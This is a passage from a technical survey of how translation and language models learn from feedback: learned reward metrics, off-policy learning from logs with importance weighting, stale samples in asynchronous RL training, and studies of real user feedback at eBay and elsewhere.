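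The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, which combines several learned metrics to reward Google's TranslateGemma models. One is MetricX-24, which predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The system reverses this scale so that better translations get higher rewards, and it gives the metric no reference translation. Another metric, AutoMQM, marks the errors within a translation, and a separate model marks unnatural passages. These marks give individual words their own rewards. People supplied such marks in the 2020 experiments on error marking, but a model can mark every translation the system samples.

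Combining metrics also guards against the errors of any one of them. *CAT-Translate* (2026), which covers small models for Japanese and English, uses MetricX-24 as its main reward but adds BLEU for this reason and to reward the accurate translation of specific terms. BLEU needs reference translations, though, so only developers who have them can add it.

A developer who uses one of these metrics may not need to collect any ratings. But the metrics predict the opinions of annotators who evaluated translations for research, so they may not suit a shopping site, for example, where customers mainly need translated product titles to find the right item.

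## Can a model learn from the logs of an earlier system?

In normal use, a translation service logs each source sentence, the translation the user saw, and some sign of its quality, such as a star rating. Kreutzer and colleagues, in their 2020 overview, also suggest recording whether users copy a translation unchanged or correct it. They regret that developers mostly use such logs for a one-off check and then forget about them.

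Training later on such a log keeps hostile or misread feedback away from the live model. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) adds that live updates would slow the service and that developers want to test a new version before anyone uses it.

Training on an earlier system's logs creates a statistical problem because the ratings are for the old model's outputs, and the new model would produce different ones. Researchers call this off-policy or counterfactual learning, because it involves estimating what ratings users would have given the new model's outputs.

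### Reweighting the log

Let $\mu$ be the logging policy, the deployed model that produced the logged outputs, and let $\pi$ be the model in training. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns the new model's expected reward into an average over the old model's outputs:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(y)$$

The log is a sample from $\mu$, so an average over its $n$ entries estimates the right-hand side:

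$$\hat{V}^{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

This is inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the probability $\mu$ with which the old model chose the output. The ratio, called the importance weight, exceeds 1 for outputs that the new model would choose more often than the old one did.

Suppose the old model produced outputs A, B and C from the earlier example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new model would produce them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

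| Output | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.8 | 2.13 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Without weighting, the logged rewards average 0.55, the old model's expected reward. With weighting, they average 0.70, the new model's expected reward. However, a single weighted reward has a variance of 0.88, compared with 0.05 for a reward from the new model's own outputs. An equally precise estimate of the new model's quality therefore takes about 18 times as many ratings from the log.

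Long outputs make this far worse, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If all 100 tokens of a response are 5% more probable under the new model, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Under the old model, each token's ratio averages exactly 1. If the ratios also vary independently with variance $v$, the weight of a $T$-token output has variance

$$(1 + v)^T - 1$$

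If $v = 0.01$, ratios typically differ from 1 by about 10%, and the variance is 0.22 for 20 tokens, 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. The average weight is still 1, but nearly all weights are close to zero and a few are very large, so an update depends almost entirely on the few outputs with large weights.

### Logs without exploration

Importance weights also require that the old model had some chance of producing every output the new model might choose. Commercial translation systems usually don't meet this condition. They show users the most probable translation every time, because a sampled one would often be worse. The alternatives never appear in the log, so no weight can compensate for their absence.

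Suppose a system always shows output A, which users rate 0.5. Users might rate output B 0.8 or 0.1, but the log would be the same in both cases, so no algorithm could tell from it whether to switch to B. John Langford and colleagues (2008) and Alexander Strehl and colleagues (2010) proved that learning from logs can be impossible without exploration. A system whose choices change over time provides some exploration, but companies don't replace their translation systems often enough for this to help much.

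### Training on the most probable outputs anyway

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried to learn from such a log despite these results. They treated the old system's probability as 1 for every logged translation, which reduces the weighted average to

$$\hat{V}^{\mathrm{DPM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t)$$

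This method, called deterministic propensity matching, no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the new model's reward. In effect, it assigns a reward of zero to every translation missing from the log, so even a bad logged translation looks better than an unlogged one.

Suppose a log contains two source sentences with one translation each, and the translations have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new model gives both translations probability 1, the objective is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Lowering the bad one's probability to 0 reduces the objective to 0.45, so training raises the probability of the bad translation. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that the objective is largest when every logged output with a positive reward has probability 1. The same is true of inverse propensity scoring on a fixed log, even if the old system sampled its outputs.

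#### Self-normalisation

One remedy is to divide by the total probability of the logged outputs:

$$\hat{V}^{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

This is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so giving probability to a bad output takes weight away from the good ones. In the example, the objective is 0.5 when both outputs have probability 1 and 0.9 when the bad one has probability 0. The gradient shows how this works:

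$$\nabla \hat{V}^{\mathrm{SN}} = \sum_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_u \pi(y_u \mid x_u)}\, \big(r_t - \hat{V}^{\mathrm{SN}}\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Like minimum risk training, self-normalisation has a built-in baseline. But its baseline is an average over different sentences, so it disadvantages hard sentences just as a running average does.

Even in the two-sentence example, the objective still does not reward making the good translation likely. If the good output has probability 0.001 and the bad one 0, the objective is 0.0009/0.001, which is again 0.9. More generally, the objective is largest when the model gives zero probability to every logged output except those with the highest reward in the log. It does not depend on where the remaining probability goes, so the new model could produce worse translations than the old system and still reach the maximum.

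Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 from each reward in the plain objective would work better in this small example, because the objective would then be largest when the good output has probability 1 and the bad one 0. But a fixed baseline gives no more information than self-normalisation about what the model should write instead of the bad translation.

#### Adding a reward model

To fill this gap, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler trained a reward model $\hat{r}$ on the log and used it to score alternative translations. With $\bar{\pi}_t$ as the probability of logged output $t$ divided by the average probability of all logged outputs, their doubly controlled objective is

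$$\hat{V}^{\mathrm{DC}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[ \big(r_t - c\, \hat{r}(x_t, y_t)\big)\, \bar{\pi}_t + c \sum_y \hat{r}(x_t, y)\, \pi(y \mid x_t) \Big]$$

The second sum is the reward that the reward model predicts for the new model, over all candidate translations. The other term corrects the predictions with the logged ratings. The coefficient $c$ can be 1 or, as with any control variate, the value that minimises variance.

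Suppose that in the example the reward model predicts 0.8 for the good translation and 0.2 for the bad one. Each sentence also has one unlogged alternative, with predicted rewards of 0.3 for the good translation's alternative and 0.5 for the bad one's. With $c = 1$, the three objectives have the following values:

| Probability of good output | Probability of bad output | Plain | Self-normalised | Doubly controlled |
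|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Only the doubly controlled objective is highest when the model keeps the good translation and replaces the bad one.

The method adapts doubly robust estimation, which uses true importance weights in place of $\bar{\pi}_t$ and is correct on average if either the logging probabilities or the reward model's predictions are correct. This guarantee doesn't hold for a log of the most probable outputs. In the example, if the predictions of 0.3 and 0.5 for the unlogged translations were wrong, the log would contain no evidence of the error.

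### Simulated translation logs

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these objectives on linear translation systems. A German-to-English system translated 122,000 sentences from TED talks, and a French-to-English system translated 30,000 sentences of news. The researchers logged the most probable translation of each sentence and used its sentence-level BLEU score as a simulated rating. They trained new models on the logs and chose the stopping point and learning rate using BLEU against held-out references. The table shows BLEU on the test sets.

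| Training | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalised | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| Doubly controlled, $c = 1$ | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| Doubly controlled, best $c$ | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| Supervised, on references | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The best method gained 2.02 points on TED talks, about 70% of the gain from supervised tuning, and 1.13 points on news, about 40%. Adjusting $c$ mattered mainly on TED talks, where $c$ averaged 1.35. On news, $c$ never rose above 1.14, so the result was almost the same as with $c = 1$.

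The reward model seems to have helped even though it predicted the quality of individual translations poorly. Its average prediction was within 1 BLEU point of the true average, but its prediction for a randomly chosen translation was off by 15 points on TED talks and 11 on news.

#### Did sampling the logged translations help?

The researchers also created logs by sampling translations from the old system, which real services would avoid. On TED talks, doubly robust learning with the best $c$ then gained 2.09 points, compared with 2.02 from the log without sampling. The two kinds of log differed significantly only on TED talks with $c = 1$, where the gain was 2.04 with sampling and 1.41 without. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler conclude that logging only the most probable translation is acceptable. That is reasonable for these systems, though finding few significant differences doesn't prove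 that sampling is useless.

Their explanation is implicit exploration. The system shows one translation per sentence, but it may translate the same word differently in different contexts. If it translates the German word "Bank" as "bank" in some sentences and "bench" in others, the log contains ratings for both choices. The researchers cite similar evidence from online advertising, where differences between users and pages provided enough variety for learning.

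This does not contradict the impossibility results. Ratings of one sentence are informative about another only if the model assumes that the two are related. These systems had only 12 or 14 adjustable weights and used them for every translation, so each rating affected how they ranked translations of every sentence. A neural model also shares parameters between sentences, but it has far more parameters. If the old system always makes the same mistake with a word, the log will contain no correct translation of that word.

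#### Logs as a test

A company might also want to use its log to check whether a new system is better before releasing it. The researchers tested this by sampling the old system's translations of 10,000 sentences and using the simulated ratings to predict the supervised system's BLEU score. On TED talks, the three estimators overestimated the score by 4 to 8 points on average. On news, one underestimated it by 7.8 points, one overestimated it by 6.6, and the one with the best $c$ overestimated it by about 1.

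They conclude that standard off-policy evaluation applies to translation. But the supervised systems were only about 3 points better than the old ones, so most of the estimates were off by more than the difference a company would want to detect. The estimates could still rank systems correctly if the errors were similar for each system, but the experiment did not test this.

#### Moving to neural models

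Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler point out that self-normalisation is hard to use with neural models, because the denominator covers the whole log. The linear experiments used batches of 10,000 or 30,000 sentences, far too many for a neural model's memory. A later version, which the 2020 overview describes, computes the denominator with parameters $\theta'$ from an earlier iteration:

$$\hat{V}^{\mathrm{OSL}}(\theta) = \frac{\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} r_b\, \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

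where $B$ is the size of a small batch and $T$ is now the number of entries in the log. Kreutzer and colleagues say that this discourages the model from making low-reward outputs more probable. The formula doesn't obviously support that. While $\theta'$ is fixed, the denominator is a constant, so an update has the same direction as with the plain objective and differs only in size. Steps get smaller as logged outputs become more probable, which may delay the degenerate solution, but a baseline would still be necessary to push bad outputs down.

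### Stale samples in large-model training

Developers who train a language model against a reward model have a milder version of the same problem. They usually generate text with one program and train with another, because each is much faster at its own job. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a generation library produced text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. If generation and training take turns, expensive processors sit idle, and training can't start until the slowest response in each batch is finished. Running both at once avoids this, but the model then trains on responses from an earlier version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that running both at once would make it easier to spread training over several data centres, since the versions could synchronise less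 often.

These samples are much more useful than a translation company's log. The older version is usually only a few updates behind, it sampled its responses instead of always giving the most probable one, and the software can record their probabilities. Training can therefore use importance weights, as PPO does in its clipped ratio. When the old responses become too stale, a reward model or answer checker can score new ones.

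Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how well training tolerates stale data by generating $N$ batches at a time and training on them one after another. They used Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. PPO did best with $N = 1$ and nearly as well with $N = 2$, then got steadily worse as $N$ rose to 64. Staleness mainly slowed learning, while the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model stayed about the same.

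Online DPO tolerated stale samples best. It samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss, and it was the only method tested that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Supervised training on the better of two responses did not tolerate stale samples well, so the comparison within each pair seems to matter more than having two samples. Larger models also tolerated stale samples better, while a larger reward model made no difference.

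Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training at the same time, with samples one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached the same win rate as with ordinary training, 57.2%, in 38% less time. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes with ordinary training. The paper calls the mathematics run 68% faster and suggests that asynchronous training may suit reasoning tasks especially well. But the 68% is an increase in speed. The run took 41% less time, almost the same saving as for the chatbot. They also acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably beat their own setup.

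#### Staleness and the learning rate

Staleness depends on the size of the updates between versions as well as their number, because a large step changes the model more than a small one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using GRPO, without further corrections for staleness, and sent new parameters to the generator once every $S$ updates. The highest learning rate that avoided collapse was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so synchronising every 32 updates instead of every 8 would lower this limit to about a quarter.

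Above that limit, lowering the learning rate mostly postponed the collapse. Halving it roughly doubled the number of updates before the reward suddenly fell. A short test can therefore miss the instability, because the reward may still be rising when the test ends.

### The generator and the trainer disagree

Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding numbers in a different order can change the total. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the importance weight of a token into two ratios:

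$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the probability the generator computes, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the probability the trainer computes with the same parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the trainer's probability after further updates. If these are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.57, the weight is 1.04 × 1.10 = 1.14. The 4% comes from the difference between the two programs, and the 10% comes from staleness.

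The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components, called experts, for each token. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert and substantially change the token's probability. Staleness has a similar effect. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a single update to a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts active for the same response.

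*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a system in which the generator and trainer compute exactly the same probabilities, and found that the mismatch alone can make training unstable. Recomputing the old probabilities in the trainer, a common practice, did not fully solve the problem. This makes sense because recomputing measures staleness accurately, but the generator still chose the tokens.

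In asynchronous training, the model's parameters may change while it is generating a response, so one response may contain tokens from several versions of the model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exact weights are harder to obtain in this setting and that most research on weighting has assumed synchronous training.

### One weight per token or one per response?

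When a reward applies to the whole response, the unbiased gradient multiplies every token's contribution by the full product of ratios, the sequence-level weight whose variance makes long outputs difficult. PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio $\rho_t$. This corrects for how often the old model chose that token in that context, but not for how often the new model would reach the context or how it would continue afterwards.

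Zheng, Lin and colleagues show that token-level weights are a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_{t} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t} \delta_t$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is the one that token-level weights produce. The approximation leaves out products such as $\delta_1 \delta_2$. If the ratios for a 100-token response typically differ from 1 by 0.1% in random directions, their product typically differs from 1 by about 1%, and ignoring it does little harm. If they differ by 10%, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in one direction or the other. Token-level weights therefore depend on keeping the two models close.

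#### The case for sequence-level ratios

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which the Qwen team at Alibaba introduced in July 2025, gives every token in a response the same ratio:

$$s(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it is not the importance weight of the response. A 100-token response with ratios of 1.05 throughout would have a true weight of about 130, but GSPO's ratio is only 1.05. Averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens, which is why the GSPO experiments clipped changes of more than 0.03% or 0.04%, while their GRPO runs allowed 20% or 27%.

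The developers argue that token-level weights misapply importance sampling, which relies on averaging over many samples, because each weight comes from a single sampled token. This objection is not very convincing, since a sequence-level weight also comes from a single sampled response, and in both cases the averaging happens over the batch. Their other argument, that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, is stronger, but GSPO only partly does this because it takes the root.

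In training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO remained stable and reached higher scores than GRPO with the same amount of computation. GRPO trained properly only with routing replay, which reuses the old model's choice of experts when calculating the new probabilities. GSPO's success may not be due to weighting by the sequence-level ratio, however. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed this weighting but kept the rule for clipping whole responses, and the learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped. This makes sense if the clipping ranges are very narrow, because most of the remaining weights are then close to 1. The experiment suggests that GSPO works mainly by excluding responses whose probability has already changed too much.

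The Qwen team's paper on stable training, published five months after GSPO, was more favourable to token-level weights. In experiments on another 30-billion-parameter model, a basic policy gradient with token-level weights was the most stable method when each batch was used for a single update. With several updates per batch, it also needed clipping and routing replay to remain stable. Replay brings the two models closer, but it also introduces a bias by making the trained model use experts it would not always choose.

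| Weight on each token's gradient | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ignores the difference between the models | No added variance |
| The token's own ratio | Small only while the models are close | Does not build up with length |
| Product of all ratios | None | Can grow exponentially with length |
| GSPO's geometric mean | Some, as it is not the true weight | Low |

*HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit, and instead divides each response into segments according to the model's uncertainty.

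### Limiting the damage from large weights

Many developers cap the weights, a method called truncated importance sampling. In the example with outputs A, B and C, a cap of 2 lowers B's weight from 2.67 to 2. The variance of a single estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.48, but the average falls from the correct 0.70 to 0.54. The capped estimate has a smaller expected squared error with up to 15 samples. With more samples, the uncapped estimate is more accurate, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. For long responses, the uncapped variance is so large that capping can still reduce the expected error with far more samples.

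A single cap treats common and rare tokens alike, although a rare token's probability can double without much effect on the distribution. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Killian (2026) therefore makes the cap stricter for tokens with a high probability under the model. This bounds the variance term of the error but adds a bias that depends on how much weight the cap removes. The method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. Raising very small weights reduced accuracy.

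Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, reduce the learning rate when a few responses dominate a batch. They detect this with the effective sample size, for which the usual formula is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with equal weights count as four, but with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 they count as only 1.17, so the update contains little more information than a single response. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in this effective count reliably predicted the increase in variance. They kept training stable with samples up to 128 updates old by lowering the learning rate for batches with a low count and using a baseline that minimises variance for stale data.

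*Beyond Precision* (2026) also proposes changing the learning rate, through a schedule. It reports that capping weights, or discarding samples whose weights are too large, sometimes only delays a collapse. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that an unstable run can improve for a long time before it fails.

### Avoiding weights altogether

Developers can also avoid stale data. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) runs generation and training at the same time but still trains only on responses from the current model, so it needs no correction for old samples. However, this prevents developers from reusing responses they have already generated.

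*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) argues for keeping old responses as training data. Its off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. The paper proposes adding human data as a next step.

Another approach starts from the same formula as DPO. The formula implies that, for the optimal policy, $r - \beta \log (\pi^* / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for every output to a given input. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, it is about 0.59 for A, B and C. A model can therefore learn by reducing the differences between these values, whichever system produced the outputs. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) bases its method, AGRO, on this condition. In a small test with every output drawn from the reference model, AGRO converged to the optimal policy, while an ordinary policy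 gradient with a KL penalty did not.

This does not require the logging probabilities, which a translation company may not have recorded. But the condition requires comparing outputs for the same input, and a typical log has only one rated translation per sentence. A second model would then have to predict the common value for each sentence, much as a critic does, and the log would still contain no evidence about translations that users never saw.

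## What happened when real users supplied the feedback?

Most of the experiments so far used scores computed from references, or judgements by people researchers had recruited and instructed. Customers rate an output only if they feel like it, and for their own reasons. In the few published attempts to learn from customers, overall ratings such as stars and thumbs up or down were uninformative or misleading. Signals about particular words or actions worked better, although much of the evidence comes from the companies that use them.

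### Star ratings at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test on real ratings. It used English-to-Spanish translations of eBay product titles. Shoppers could hover over a translated title to see the English original, then give the translation one to five stars. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The researchers averaged each title's ratings, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

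Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again to find out what the shoppers' star ratings measured. The correlation between the experts' average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, so the two were practically unrelated. The experts hardly agreed among themselves either, with a kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so it probably exaggerates how much they disagreed. Even so, noise in the experts' ratings would have weakened any correlation with the shoppers'.

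Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. By majority vote, they agreed with 42.3%, mostly high ratings, and they tended to reject the low ones. In one case, shoppers gave a translated list of bean varieties one star, while experts gave it 4.66. Shoppers may have been reacting to the picture, the product or the purchase, but the researchers couldn't tell which from the log.

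A reward model trained on the star ratings learned almost nothing. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with unseen ratings, compared with 0.88 for a model of the same design trained on simulated BLEU scores. A model trained on squared error tends to predict values near the average. This works for the simulated scores, which are roughly normally distributed, but not for the skewed star ratings.

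Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation model on the log with neural versions of the self-normalised and doubly controlled objectives. As a control, they shuffled the ratings among the translations. The table compares the resulting BLEU scores with those from a simulated log of product titles.

| Training | Simulated ratings | Shoppers' stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Self-normalised | 30.19 | 28.19 |
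| Self-normalised, shuffled ratings | 28.20 | 28.19 |
| Doubly controlled | 31.11 | 28.41 |

Shuffling the simulated ratings removed the whole gain, so the gain came from those ratings. Users' star ratings had produced no gain, and shuffling them changed nothing. With the star ratings, the doubly controlled objective raised the reward model's estimate of user satisfaction, but TER, which counts errors, also rose from 57.58 to 64.25. The reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

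### Copying a better translator

The researchers got much better results when they ignored the ratings and treated the logged translations as references. In the table, "mixed" training combines supervised training with minimum risk training. Minimum risk training samples five translations of each title and scores them by BLEU against the logged one.

| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 |
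| Supervised, all logged titles | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| Mixed, all logged titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Mixed, five-star titles only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Mixed, random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

Training on only the translated titles that users rated five stars gave no significant advantage over training on a random selection, and training on all the titles did at least as well. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the model benefited from seeing translations in the right domain rather than from the feedback.

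This makes sense because the logged translations came from eBay's production system, which handled product titles far better than the starting model. The starting model had been trained on public text such as parliamentary proceedings and subtitles, which included no product titles. Every logged title was therefore a useful example, regardless of its star rating. Filtering by rating could only improve on this by removing bad examples, and the ratings did not identify them.

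The ratings-based objectives made poor use of the same examples. They subtracted the average reward, so training made below-average titles less likely and the others more likely. Because the star ratings were uninformative, these updates probably cancelled out most of what the model could have learned from the production system.

A company that tries to improve its production system by retraining it on the system's own output has no better translator to copy, so the six-point gain here is weak evidence of what that company could expect.

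### What shoppers searched for

eBay also had a less direct signal. When a shopper types a Spanish query, eBay translates it into English, searches for matching products and translates their titles back into Spanish. The researchers logged the query whenever a shopper clicked on a translated title. They dropped cases where the query was the same in both languages, or where over 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 clicks, about 15% of the original collection.

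They assumed that a good title translation uses the shopper's own words, and scored each one by the share of query words it contains:

$$\mathrm{recall}(y, q) = \frac{\text{number of words in } q \text{ that occur in } y}{\text{number of words in } q}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the title's length, but its worked example uses the version above. In that example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The title's translation contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura" for lock, so it scored 0.5.

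The click only determines which titles enter the data. The useful information is in the query, which serves as a partial reference translation that the shopper wrote without being asked. The query also provides feedback on individual words, so a matching word can be rewarded even if the rest of the title is poor.

Training on these word rewards alone would have taught the model to output only query words, so the researchers combined the rewards with supervised training on the logged titles. They also counted near matches to allow for typing errors.

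| Training | BLEU | TER | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Mixed, all clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Mixed, only titles with every query word | 34.17 | 47.72 | – |
| Word rewards from queries | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

The paper's text reports a 12-point improvement in recall, but its results show about 22. Most of that gain again came from copying the production system. The queries contributed 0.13 BLEU points, about one point of TER and 4.9 points of recall, based on the difference between the second and last rows.

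Those 4.9 points matter because the trained model overtook the system it was copying, whose logged translations had a recall of only 65.33. The extra information must have come from shoppers. However, training rewarded recall, and a title can match shoppers' queries and still be mistranslated. For a set of make-up brushes, the trained model chose the shoppers' word for "brushes" but translated "foundation" as "fundación", the word for a charitable institution. The paper reports no test with live shoppers, so we don't know whether the new titles helped anyone find a product.

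### Judging a map query piece by piece

In the same year, *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) reported a gain from human judgements of logged outputs. The model turned English questions about places into queries for OpenStreetMap, a geographical database maintained by volunteers. Few people can write such queries, and checking the answers is often impractical. For instance, checking the number of hotels in Paris would mean counting all 951 listed in the database.

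Lawrence and Riezler converted each query into a short list of plain statements describing, for example, the town it searches and the kind of place it looks for. A person answered yes or no to each statement, and a program mapped the answers back to the tokens responsible. Nine recruited users judged 995 queries this way, each query once. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, and less than 10 seconds for 728 of the queries.

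Training then raised the probability of the tokens that users had approved and ignored the rest. Other researchers used the same loss in 2018 for highlighted words in translations. The table gives F1, which combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. The right-hand column uses a much larger log, with judgements simulated by comparison with the correct queries.

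| Training | 995 human-judged queries | 22,765 simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised, fully correct queries only | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One score per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One score per query, normalised | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| One score per token | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| One score per token, normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

"Normalised" means self-normalised using slightly older parameters. The best method gained 0.99 points from human judgements, significantly outperforming both the starting model and supervised training on correct queries. The gain is small, but the method had only a small log to learn from.

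Lawrence and Riezler call token-level rewards essential, but the human data alone would not justify that. Scoring tokens instead of whole queries added only 0.07 points without normalisation and 0.43 with it. The simulated log supports the claim better, with gains of 2.05 and 1.50 points. Over half of the queries in that log contained a mistake, and a single score of 0 for the whole query would have given no credit for the correct parts.

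In about 90% of the test questions that human feedback fixed, the original model had used a wrong map label. For example, it used the label for retail land when a question asked about a florist, while the trained model used the label for flower shops. Yes-or-no feedback doesn't supply the right label, so presumably the model had generated it for another question and a user had approved it.

#### Why these judgements worked better than stars

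Users of the map system answered questions that had a right answer, such as "Is the town Paris?", whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a string of translated keywords deserves three stars or four. Unrelated matters such as a picture, a price or a late delivery could not influence their answers. The users had also agreed to do the task, although the researchers did not measure how accurate they were. Users marked 53% of the queries as entirely correct, while 46% of the larger log matched the reference queries exactly. Some users may have been too generous, or some correct queries may have been written differently from the reference.

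The source of the logged outputs matters too. The map log came from the model that Lawrence and Riezler wanted to improve, so copying its correct outputs added little, and the rest of the gain had to come from the judgements. At eBay, by contrast, copying alone brought a gain of six points.

The studies differ in task, size and raters, so they can't show which of these differences mattered most. Star ratings can still help, since five-point ratings from instructed students led to a modest improvement through a reward model in the controlled 2018 study. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues say the noise in the eBay log may have been high enough to prevent learning altogether, and argue that research on learning from people should include interface design.

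### The price of experimenting on live users

Training on logs avoids the need to show customers experimental outputs. A 2017 translation competition was meant to test the alternative, in which a system learns while serving users. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the data came from real commerce, but a program simulated the users by comparing each translation with a hidden reference.

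Editors had rewritten many of those references for Amazon's customers. About half of the data had originally been translated from English to German, so for that half the hidden reference was the seller's own English. For example, a German phrase meaning "for strong, shiny nails" had the reference "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine", so a correct translation would have scored badly. Averaging over many scores could not remove such faults from the simulated feedback.

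One neural learner beat its static version, but none of the linear learners did. Their static counterpart scored 229,622 in total, while the three learners scored between 208,465 and 225,535. Most of the learning happened in the first 100,000 of the roughly 1.3 million sentences.

Exploration temporarily lowered translation quality in the University of Maryland's entry. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017) report in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* that selecting training sentences similar to the product descriptions raised BLEU by about 1.5 points without using any feedback. When they added actor-critic learning, the system had to sample its translations, and quality fell by about 3 points. It recovered after feedback on about 40,000 sentences.

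Even that recovery may be overstated, because the team measured it on the development service, where the critic had already trained on 320,000 scored translations. Software faults sent some translations to the final test in the wrong order, so the team had no complete result there. In a real service, giving 40,000 customers worse translations would be a considerable harm, though more cautious sampling would reduce it.

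### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, learns from live users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. A bad suggestion distracts the user only briefly.

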